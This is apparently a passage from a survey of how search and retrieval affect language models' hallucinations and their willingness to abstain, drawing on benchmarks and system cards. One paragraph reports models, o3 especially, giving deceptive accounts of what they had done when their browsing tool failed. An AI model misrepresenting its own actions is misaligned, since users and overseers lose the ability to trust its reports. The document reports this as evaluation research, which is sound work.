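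Deleting pages for one question can also damage another, because a page that supports the first question may be evidence for the second or one of its misleading pages. Keeping one complete snapshot and giving the search tool a list of blocked documents for each question is safer. The tool has to apply the list before it picks the top five results. If it removed documents afterwards, the agent could get fewer than five results and learn to treat the missing ones as a signal to abstain.

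A test on a fixed snapshot can also fail because the model answers from memory. In *LENS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a ReAct agent on 150 HotpotQA questions over a raw Wikipedia dump. Only 70.7% of its answers had support in the text it retrieved. Some of the rest may have been fabricated, but a model can also remember many facts about famous people and films. Wang and colleagues therefore reported closed-book scores as a reference.

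In an invented example, a model still answers 45 of 300 questions correctly after the evidence for them is removed from the snapshot. For 12 of those questions, the logs include a retrieved passage that contains the answer, so those passages also need to be removed and the questions rerun. The model answers 25 of the other 33 correctly in repeated closed-book runs too, which suggests that those answers came from memory. The remaining eight could be lucky guesses or facts that the model recalls only some of the time.

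The experimenter should report the 25 separately, because they aren't clear failures to abstain. But closed-book runs aren't a perfect test of memory, because a retrieved page about Temple's films may help a model recall her diplomatic career when the question alone didn't.

### Asking about later facts

With a time-split corpus, the experimenter stores the documents as they stood on one date and asks about facts that arose later. The *Minecraft* snapshot works this way. Nothing has to be deleted, so the pages still fit together as they did on that date.

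A second snapshot from a later date makes the test stronger, because identically worded questions are unanswerable on the older snapshot and answerable on the newer one. The difference in results between the snapshots gives the effect of having the answer available, but it also includes the effect of any other changes to the pages. The experimenter should therefore also run some questions whose answers are the same in both.

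A fixed snapshot can still contain passages that leak later information. A company may describe a product months before its release, or an old page may have been edited after the cutoff without a change of date. The forecasting check in OWE-Bench suggests a way to find such leaks. If a model answers questions about later events better with the old snapshot than without it, someone should read what it retrieved. A better score doesn't prove a leak, since older pages can support good guesses, but the log will usually show which of the two happened.

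Memory is a problem here whenever the model is newer than the facts. A time-split corpus can be a fair test for one model but useless for its successor, whose training text includes the pages the experimenter left out. Companies give only approximate dates for the end of their training data, so closed-book runs are necessary even for a model that seems old enough. The researchers will eventually have to move both dates forward and write new questions. Removed-evidence tests don't expire this way, but even at the start, their facts are never certain to be new to the model.

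### How closely a snapshot matches live search

Several teams have compared stored pages with live search. Bosse and colleagues (2025), at the company FutureSearch, built RetroSearch, a tool that searches a large frozen set of scraped web pages. They report that, on the 89 web research tasks in *Deep Research Bench*, agents using RetroSearch performed about as well as agents on the live web. Ning and colleagues likewise found that research systems did about as well with the team's service as with commercial search.

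In a less reassuring comparison from June 2026, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model first with a "mock" search tool, which searches stored documents related to the tasks, and then with a live web search service from the company Zhipu.

| Benchmark | Stored documents | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 72.6 | 65.8 |
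| DeepResearchBench (research reports) | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| LocalSearchBench (local businesses) | 36.7 | 35.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 78.0 | 73.8 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 85.0 | 81.3 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 54.3 | 54.3 |

(Despite its name, DeepResearchBench is not the FutureSearch benchmark.) Mei and colleagues call the two sets of results strongly consistent and point out that the benchmarks keep the same relative ranking. But that only means that the same benchmarks are hard for the model in both conditions. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether two systems would keep their order, which is what most readers of a leaderboard want to know. With 400 questions per benchmark, the drops of about four points on MMLU and MMLU-Pro could be chance. The larger drops on the two research benchmarks fit Mei and colleagues' explanation that the stored documents were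 more relevant than what a live search returns.

None of these comparisons counted fabricated answers. They support using a snapshot to measure differences between conditions, but the rate of wrong answers on a snapshot may differ from the rate users of a live product will see.

Collections built around a set of questions tend to be easier than large ones. In the *LENS* experiments, the ReAct agent got 65.2% of 500 questions exactly right on small collections matched to the questions, and 42.7% of 150 on the full Wikipedia dump. The two tests used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

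Chen and colleagues tested size more directly by adding millions of pages from FineWeb to BrowseComp-Plus. They call this a tenfold increase, but their counts show an increase of almost a hundredfold, from 100,195 to 9,771,311. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding model and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They conclude that the small collection is adequate because the embedding model stayed ahead. But its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, and the test used only two weak agents that made fewer than two searches per question. The result therefore supports the ranking of the retrievers more strongly than the size of the gap between them.

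With old text, models may again answer from memory. FineWeb is a collection for training language models, and models have had years to train on the 2018 Wikipedia pages, so search will look less useful on these collections than on new or private documents. A company that wants to know how a search loop will behave on its own files will learn more from a snapshot of those files than from either collection.

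Once a company changes or withdraws a hosted model, nobody can rerun the original experiment, even with a perfect copy of the pages. If the experiment includes at least one open-weight model whose files are stored with the snapshot, others can still repeat that part of the comparison in full.

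## Questions whose answer can be found

When the answer can be found, letting a model search usually reduces its wrong answers, often by half or more. Most published comparisons used commercial models on the live web, so the exact rates depend on the pages and search engines of the time.

### Developers' own comparisons

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, compares several models with browsing on and off. The prompts come from two public sets. LongFact contains prompts for detailed responses about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and FActScore contains prompts for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each response, then used a browsing tool to check them in batches of ten. The table shows the percentage of wrong claims without and with browsing.

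| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Browsing reduced errors most on biographies. OpenAI found that 24.2% of o3's claims on FActScore were wrong without browsing and 5.7% with it. The singleton argument of Kalai and colleagues would predict this, because biographies are full of arbitrary facts. Browsing made little difference on questions about concepts, which models already answer fairly well because many documents explain the same concepts, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it. Browsing also made up for o4-mini's weaker recall. On FActScore, o4-mini made far more errors than o3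 without browsing and slightly fewer with it.

The comparison may make browsing look more accurate than it is. The checker also used the web, so if a model copied a false claim from a page, the checker could have found the same page and accepted the claim. A model can also lower its error rate by leaving out the details it is least sure of, and the charts don't show how many claims each response made.

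OpenAI also tested prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, but only with browsing on. GPT-5 thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 22.0% for o3. GPT-5 thinking's claim error rate was several times higher than on the public sets, perhaps because real users ask messier questions or because this test used a different grader. When people independently assessed the grader's claims, they agreed with it 75% of the time. The card's SimpleQA test, by contrast, covers only answers without web access.

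These models are now more than a year old, and the hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no equivalent comparison for newer models. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and reports that it makes substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This test favours a new model because the conversations come from cases where older models failed, and it doesn't isolate the effect of search.

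### Long answers with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much higher error rates on harder questions. It used 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code. Each one starts a three-turn conversation in which a second model writes the follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims.

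For the first three subjects, a judging model extracted claims, searched for the cited sources and read their full text where necessary, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. To keep the cost down, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled five claims from each response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims. For code, they judged 600 whole responses. A response failed if its code installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

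They tested two models both with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent, again without search first.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Code | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

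Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on code, are small enough to be due to chance. Even if every claim were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 points for law and 5 points for code.

The hallucination rates without search overstate how often the models invent facts, because a true statement attached to the wrong paper also counts as a hallucination. A model working from memory has to remember its citations as well as its facts, so some of the improvement with search must come from better references for claims that were already true.

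Outside the coding questions, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared in later turns. A search loop also rereads its own text, so it can repeat its errors in the same way.

### News from the same day

Models can't have memorised today's news, so news questions test retrieval more directly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models with web search on 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, each with five answer options, from same-day stories on six BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Software scored the models' choices.

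Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage on questions it had written itself. Suzgun and colleagues also ran the English questions with search off. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, a drop of 31 to 46 points per model. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 per daily set of 25 questions.

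This is strong evidence that search supplies facts the models lack. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because the five options didn't include "I don't know". Without search, a model that would otherwise have abstained had to guess, and each wrong guess made search look more useful.

The options also helped the models find the right answer. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without options, collecting 850 pairs of responses. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three judging models graded the responses. The models' ranking stayed the same. Even with search, nearly three in ten responses without options weren't correct, although some of these may have been abstentions. People haven't checked the judging models' labels.

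Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often found English sources, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. All requests came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. BBC Hindi also publishes more local stories, and the models were less accurate on those in every language.

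### What goes wrong after a search

Across all six languages, the chatbots made about 1,500 errors. Three judging models sorted 1,497 of them by cause, using a majority vote. All three agreed in 54.5% of cases and each chose a different cause in 9.4%, so the figures for the smaller categories are rough estimates.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing relevant, or not enough | 38.8% |
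| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Model found the answer but gave it in a form the software couldn't score | 9.2% |
| Model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
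| Model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two rows make up 71.5% of the errors, which is why Suzgun and colleagues regard retrieval as the main bottleneck. The first row combines several problems, including searches the model never made, badly worded queries and pages the search engine didn't return. The study doesn't give a share for each. Badly worded queries probably account for a large part of the row, since Kale's annotators blamed queries for at least half of the errors that followed a search on dated facts.

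Some pages can't be retrieved, however good the query is. The BBC, for example, restricts automated access to its site. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. Suzgun and colleagues think these differences may reflect how strictly providers follow such restrictions as much as how well their search engines work. The models could still answer correctly from another outlet that reported the same fact.

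In the second row, the models usually reported their sources accurately. One Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English maritime reports gave 10% to 12%, and a model that used those reports got the question wrong. A source supports that answer, so it isn't fabricated. Such an answer isn't always a clear mistake either, because the researchers followed the article's wording even when other sources were more precise, as with a rounded figure for the length of the India–Bangladesh border. The table has no row for false sources because the BBC's version counted as correct even if it was mistaken.

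Models misread their sources more often in a different kind of test. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a single-shot retrieval system and gave it 3,108 questions about company reports, court judgments and medical records. It answered 832 incorrectly. Their software attributed 239 of these errors to the way the system had split documents into passages, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to the model that wrote the answer. Of those 272, 178 were misinterpretations, which made up 21% of all errors. Many of the questions needed facts about two companies or two defendants, which are easy to mix up. But the software agreed with human annotators on the stage responsible only 57.8% of the time, and on the specific type of error only 40.3% of the time.

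The software labelled 34 of the 832 errors as fabricated content, and Leung and colleagues conclude that fabrication is relatively rare in such systems. That number is too low because they assign each error only to the first stage that failed. For example, when asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, the system answered New York. The documents didn't include the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York. The system's answer was fabricated, but it counts as a reranking error.

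The first row of the news table hides fabrications in the same way. If a search finds nothing and the model guesses an answer, a table of causes records only the failed search. Better retrieval would prevent the error, but the model could also avoid it by abstaining, if the test allowed that.

Citations can fail even when the search finds a suitable source. On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Nearly all the remaining hallucinations were of this second kind. In one case, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper specifies that the answers shouldn't change.

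Models without a search tool often invent references. GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations in literature reviews wrong, according to a researcher quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*. A claim that its cited source doesn't support is harder for a user to notice than an invented reference, because the link works and leads to a real paper on the right subject.

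Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models could find papers but couldn't open PDFs from the links. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read. The gap between the two may therefore come partly from their choice of sources. Even so, a model is making up details when it describes those of a paper it couldn't open and doesn't reliably remember.

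The judge's labels are accurate enough to make the large drops credible. On more than 120 claims, they matched the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time for references and 87.9% for content.

### Fewer errors with the same habit of guessing

If search gives the model an answer it would otherwise have made up, there is one fabrication fewer, which is a real benefit to the user. It doesn't follow that the model has become more willing to admit ignorance. With C, W and A again standing for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions among N questions, the rate of wrong answers splits into two factors:

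W/N = (1 − C/N) × W/(W + A)

How often a model fabricates answers depends on how often it fails to give the right answer and how often it guesses when that happens. Search can greatly reduce the first without changing the second.

A low error rate on SimpleQA can reveal little about how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 thinking without web access got 55% of the questions right, got 40% wrong and abstained on the other 5%. It therefore guessed on 40 of every 45 questions it couldn't answer correctly, or 89%. Fan and colleagues put its accuracy with web search at 95.1%. Even if it guessed on every remaining question, its error rate would fall from 40% to 4.9%, so the drop alone wouldn't show that it had become less likely to guess.

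How often a model guesses can also change without search. On the same test, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5 thinking mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. Their accuracy was similar, but o4-mini guessed on 99% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 33% for GPT-5 thinking mini.

Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented works and guess on the real ones, probably because training had left enough of a trace of the real works to prompt a guess. This helps explain why search is so effective when evidence exists, since it can often answer the questions on which models would otherwise guess.

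Better retrieval doesn't necessarily reduce fabrication, though. Leung and colleagues changed how their system split documents and gave the model more passages. Incorrect responses fell from 832 to 534, but the number labelled as fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. The labels are unreliable, so this doesn't prove that the model fabricated more. Better retrieval can also change an error's label, since the software attributes an error to the model only when the model received the right passages. Still, the results give no sign that fabrication fell along with the total number of errors.

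o3's low error rate with browsing depended on the browsing tool working. When OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return error codes, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or found. The rate for GPT-5 thinking was 11%, after OpenAI had trained it to admit when it couldn't complete a task. The difference between models persists in 2026. In a similar test with no search tool available, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra, with both at their highest reasoning setting.

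Suzgun and colleagues tested how willing their news chatbots were to answer by changing one fact in each of 100 English questions and adding the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question was about the identity of the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but an option matched the article's description of the nine victims. Four models that had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got between 19% and 70% of the altered ones right. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time. The questions were designed to mislead, so these rates don't apply to everyday use, but they show that a model can be very accurate on sound questions and still answer when it shouldn't.

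## Questions that no search can answer

Some questions have no answer, such as who won a tournament that hasn't taken place. Others have an answer, but it is in neither the documents nor the model's memory. Two studies from 2026 measured whether search makes models more likely to abstain on such questions, with opposite results.

### The study in which search reduced abstention

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by researchers at Apple and Duke University, uses 1,188 questions. Half are answerable, and the other 594 fall into three groups:

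- 146 have unknown answers, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- 192 have a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- 256 are underspecified, like the earlier question about the capital of Georgia.

Nine models answered all the questions with and without a search tool. Each search returned three 100-word passages from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. A model could search up to ten times, or not at all.

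With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and the abstention rate on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The paper's figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are relative changes.

Even seven points is slightly too high, because the nine published abstention rates without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%. Most of the fall also comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, with seven declining and one rising by half a point. With 594 questions, each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so many of the individual declines could be due to chance. But nearly all of the models declined, which suggests a small real effect.

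The table gives abstention rates in percent, without search and then with it. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Kind of question | All nine models | Without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0 → 60.4 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| False premise | 69.6 → 60.7 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| Underspecified | 27.7 → 22.0 | 27.1 → 23.2 |

With Hermes3-3B excluded, search made almost no difference on questions with unknown answers. The decline occurred only in the other two groups, at about four points each.

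In one false-premise question, GPT-4o-mini was asked to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, it replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, and reversed the question to fit them by describing them as animals that eat cotton rats.

The failures on underspecified questions are often less serious. When asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama-3.2-3B first asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it described a 2004 shooting at a nightclub in Ohio and named the band on stage. It should have asked for clarification, but the event and the band are real, so the answer is a guess about the user's meaning rather than a fabrication.

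Some of the labels are also debatable. The reference answer to "Where is the star of bethlehem located?" is that the location is unclear. With search, GPT-4o-mini described the silver star that marks the traditional site of Jesus's birth in the Church of the Nativity. The paper presents this as a failure, although it is a reasonable reading of the question. The fall in abstention therefore overstates any rise in fabrication.

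### The cost of searching for nothing

The Apple and Duke team also varied how many searches o4-mini could make with its own search tool. Abstention fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search and peaked at about seven. The table shows the average of the abstention and accuracy rates, along with the paper's measure of cost.

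| Searches allowed | Average of accuracy and abstention rate | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

After three searches, the cost nearly doubled with no overall benefit. The formula for the cost measure is

tokens per correctness = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

The sum runs over all questions, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. Correct abstentions count as correct responses. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,000 and searches twice, the question adds 200 + 250 + 1,000 = 1,450 to the sum. If every question adds that much and the model gets half of them right, the result is 2,900.

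The weights are meant to reflect commercial prices, but the one for searches seems to be a mistake. At the paper's prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, but the measure counts it as only 500. This makes searching look much cheaper than it is. Even so, the average cost per correct response doubled from 382 to 765 when the nine models had search.

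For most models, answering an unanswerable question used the most resources of any outcome. Five models tended to search more when an answer was missing, retrieving between 1.8 and 2.5 times as many documents for the unanswerable half of the questions as for the answerable half.

Poor documents also led to more searching. When the team replaced Wikipedia with a noisy web collection, cost rose to 3.6 times its previous level, while the abstention rate stayed at about 50%. *DeepStress* (2026) also reports that agents based on GPT models generally searched more as document quality fell, especially at high reasoning effort.

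Training may have taught models to behave this way. In *SAAS* (2026), researchers trained a search agent with a reward that depended only on its final answers, and so gave no signal about whether a search was needed. The agent soon searched by default, and the paper's measure of unnecessary further searching rose to about 50%.

The evidence on reasoning effort is weaker. Between low and high effort, o4-mini's abstention rate fell only from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions, while its cost per correct response nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. In the paper's main comparison, the same model abstained on 49.2% of questions at its default effort, so something else about the set-up or the run mattered more than effort.

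Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on a final unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but its abstention rate stayed roughly stable after a series of unanswerable ones.

### The study in which search increased abstention

Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* questions are unanswerable only because their answers appeared after the snapshot was taken and, as far as the researchers could check, after the models were trained. A question about the armor points of copper horse armor reads just like one about iron horse armor.

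The study covers 27 models. Thirteen ran with "thinking" both on and off, making 40 configurations. Single-shot retrieval supplied five passages, and the loop could add up to two more rounds. The table gives averages over the 40 configurations, with the third row calculated as the remainder.

| | Closed-book | Single-shot retrieval | Search loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
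| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Single-shot retrieval significantly raised abstention on unanswerable questions in 38 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so they had become better at telling the two kinds apart, not simply more cautious.

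The loop then lowered abstention by ten points, undoing part of the earlier gain. About six of those points shifted to answers and four to premise denials. Abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Abstention was still higher with the loop than with closed-book answering in 37 of the 40 configurations.

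Individual models varied widely around the averages. Gemma 4 31B without thinking abstained on 6% of unanswerable questions closed-book, 83% with single-shot retrieval and 76% with the loop. For OLMo 3 32B Think, the figures were 9%, 56% and 25%, and for GPT-5 nano they were 42%, 59% and 42%.

Larger models weren't clearly better at abstaining. Across the 20 open-weight models, total size had a rank correlation of −0.24 with abstention (on a scale from −1 to 1), which could easily be due to chance, and +0.60 with accuracy. A sample of 20 can't rule out a modest effect of size on abstention, but abstention clearly didn't improve with size as much as accuracy did.

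Newer models didn't abstain more either; the correlation between release date and abstention was −0.16. But they were more likely to avoid answering by claiming that the item doesn't exist. If these premise denials count as abstentions, the correlation becomes +0.47 and statistically significant. With single-shot retrieval, for example, Qwen3.5 models abstained on 35.1% of unanswerable questions and Cohere's Command A on 69.7%. Counting premise denials raises those rates to 73.9% and 72.0%.

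Thinking had a similar effect in the closed-book condition, lowering abstention by 14 points on average, with significant falls for eight of the 13 models. It turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. If denials count as abstentions, the average fall disappears. With thinking, a model may infer that an unfamiliar item doesn't exist because its information about the game is otherwise extensive. The prompt didn't warn that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether a warning would help.

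With single-shot retrieval, thinking made almost no difference to the average abstention rate because opposite effects nearly cancelled out. With thinking on, the six Qwen3 models abstained 11.6 points more often, and the other seven models abstained 11.6 points less often.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The number of searches doesn't explain the disagreement. The Apple and Duke team compared closed-book answering with a search loop, and the same comparison in the *Minecraft* study also shows a rise, from 17.1% to 46.4%.

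Different scoring explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. The Apple and Duke study counts a correction of the premise as an abstention. The *Minecraft* study's lenient rule does the same, and it raises that study's closed-book rate from 17.1% to 49.5%, close to the 53.6% in the Apple and Duke study. So the large gap between the closed-book rates comes mostly from how each team counts premise denials. But scoring doesn't explain why the rates move in opposite directions when search is added, because under the lenient rule the *Minecraft* rate still rises to 70.2% with single-shot retrieval and 63.9% with the loop.

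Less obvious scoring differences might still explain some of the Apple and Duke result. Under a search rule in their judge's instructions, a response that expresses doubt but continues to search or answer doesn't count as an abstention. Elsewhere, the instructions accept an answer with enough caveats. The judge may therefore have been stricter when models had search. A slight difference in strictness could produce the whole 2.5-point decline among the eight models, but nobody has measured whether the judge was stricter.

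The different starting rates are also not enough to explain the opposite results. If they were, search should raise abstention in models that rarely abstain and lower it in models that often do. But abstention on underspecified questions started at only 27.7% and still fell, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the *Minecraft* study started at 56.7%, higher than almost every model in the other study, and rose to 77.7% with single-shot retrieval.

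The choice of models can't be the main reason the results differ, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. With a search loop, its abstention rate fell from 52.0% to 48.5% on the Apple and Duke questions and rose from 17.7% to 66.0% on the *Minecraft* questions.

The size of the change depends on the model, as Hermes3-3B shows. Training a model to search can have an even larger effect. *EchoSpec* (2026) applied Search-R1's training method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on questions whose evidence had been deleted. The model's abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Neither study above included a model trained this way, so a study that did might find much greater harm from search.

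Prompts are a more plausible explanation. In every condition, the *Minecraft* prompts included an instruction that the model must refuse if it didn't have the answer. The main Apple and Duke comparison had no such instruction. When the team added one for six models with search, abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Search had lowered the same six models' abstention by only about two points, so the prompt had a much larger effect. But the team compared these prompts only with search on, so the results don't show whether search would still reduce abstention in a model told to abstain.

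The *Minecraft* prompts differ in wording as well as in whether they include documents. Without documents, the model had to refuse with "I do not know the answer". With documents, it had to reply that the provided context didn't contain the answer. Models may give the second reply more readily because it only reports what the passages lack, so the wording could account for some of the 39-point rise. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because models also refused fewer answerable questions, and wording that only made refusal easier should have led them to refuse more.

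The most important difference seems to be the kind of question. A model can tell from the question alone that nobody knows the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Search can't make that clearer, but it can return predictions, similar names or past events that the model then uses in an answer. In the *Minecraft* study, nothing in the question shows that the answer is missing. A page that lists every kind of horse armor except copper gives the model a new reason to abstain.

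The Apple and Duke team's analysis of retrieved documents fits this account. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question was flawed or had no known answer. Models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when none of a question's documents contained such a sign, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them did.

However, these groups contain different questions, and those for which the search returns such documents may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. In a more direct test, the team added ten artificial documents for each question, explaining why the information was unavailable. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool rarely ranked these documents highly enough to return them.

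So the data rule out the scoring of premise denials, the starting rates and the choice of models as sufficient explanations for the reversal. They show that prompts have a large effect on abstention, but not that prompts reverse the effect of search. The explanation that fits the evidence best is that the kind of question reverses it, but this is still a conjecture. Testing it would require running both sets of questions with the same models, prompts and scoring.

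### Why searching again may lower abstention

Further searching lowered abstention in both studies. Abstention fell as o4-mini's search limit rose, and in the *Minecraft* study it was ten points lower with the loop than with single-shot retrieval.

The amount of text may be part of the cause. For the 11 models that Thakur and colleagues also tested with ten passages, average abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with the loop. In a separate test of eight models, abstention fell from 58.5% with one passage to 52.4% with five and 49.9% with ten, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 54.7% to 70.4% and then 72.2%. Going from one passage to five therefore raised accuracy a lot and lowered abstention moderately, but going from five to ten added little accuracy.

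The topic of the retrieved passages may also matter. Every *Minecraft* question opens with a short scenario, such as riding a horse across the plains. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that had inspired the scenario. These passages were on topic but didn't help answer the question. Removing the scenario from both the search query and the model's input raised abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, with increases for all ten models tested.

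More elaborate retrieval also seemed to reduce abstention. Adding query rewriting and reranking to the hybrid retriever lowered the average abstention rate across 12 models from 54.7% to 49.8%. Plain keyword search had the highest abstention rate, 59.4%, but its average accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 70.1% for the hybrid. One explanation is that better retrievers find passages that look more like an answer, whether or not they contain one. The evidence is fairly weak, since only three of the 60 comparisons between individual models' results were statistically significant.

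Thakur and colleagues caution that their design doesn't isolate the cause of the loop's lower abstention rate. The loop changes several things at once, and it can collect up to 15 passages, so even the ten-passage test doesn't exactly match the amount of text.

The step in which the model assesses its own evidence has two features that could discourage abstention. First, the prompt asks whether the context is sufficient and, if not, requests up to five follow-up questions, but it gives no option to conclude that the answer isn't available. Second, when the extra rounds run out, the software gives the model the question and all the passages but not its earlier assessments, so the model may write its final answer with no record that it twice judged the evidence insufficient.

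Passing those judgements on might not be enough, because *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop searching even when they have judged a source's results useless.

Three variations on the *Minecraft* loop would help separate the causes. Retrieving 15 passages at once would give the model as much text as the loop's maximum, but without the new queries or the assessments. A loop that fetched more results for the original query would show whether the new queries matter. A loop that included the model's earlier assessments in the final prompt would show whether losing them makes the model more likely to answer.

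## When the evidence is missing or misleading

The model had no memory of an answer to the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions. With many other questions, the retrieved passages omit the answer or get it wrong, but the answer may still be in the model's memory. The model then has to assess both its memory and the passages.

### Whether the text contains an answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave an early and clear account of this problem. They call a retrieved text C sufficient for a question Q if and only if

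there is an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q, given the information in C.

The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so software can apply it while a system is running, when no reference answer is available. The answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, and the text must settle it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Texas has a Paris too. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. A text that clearly states a false answer also counts as sufficient.

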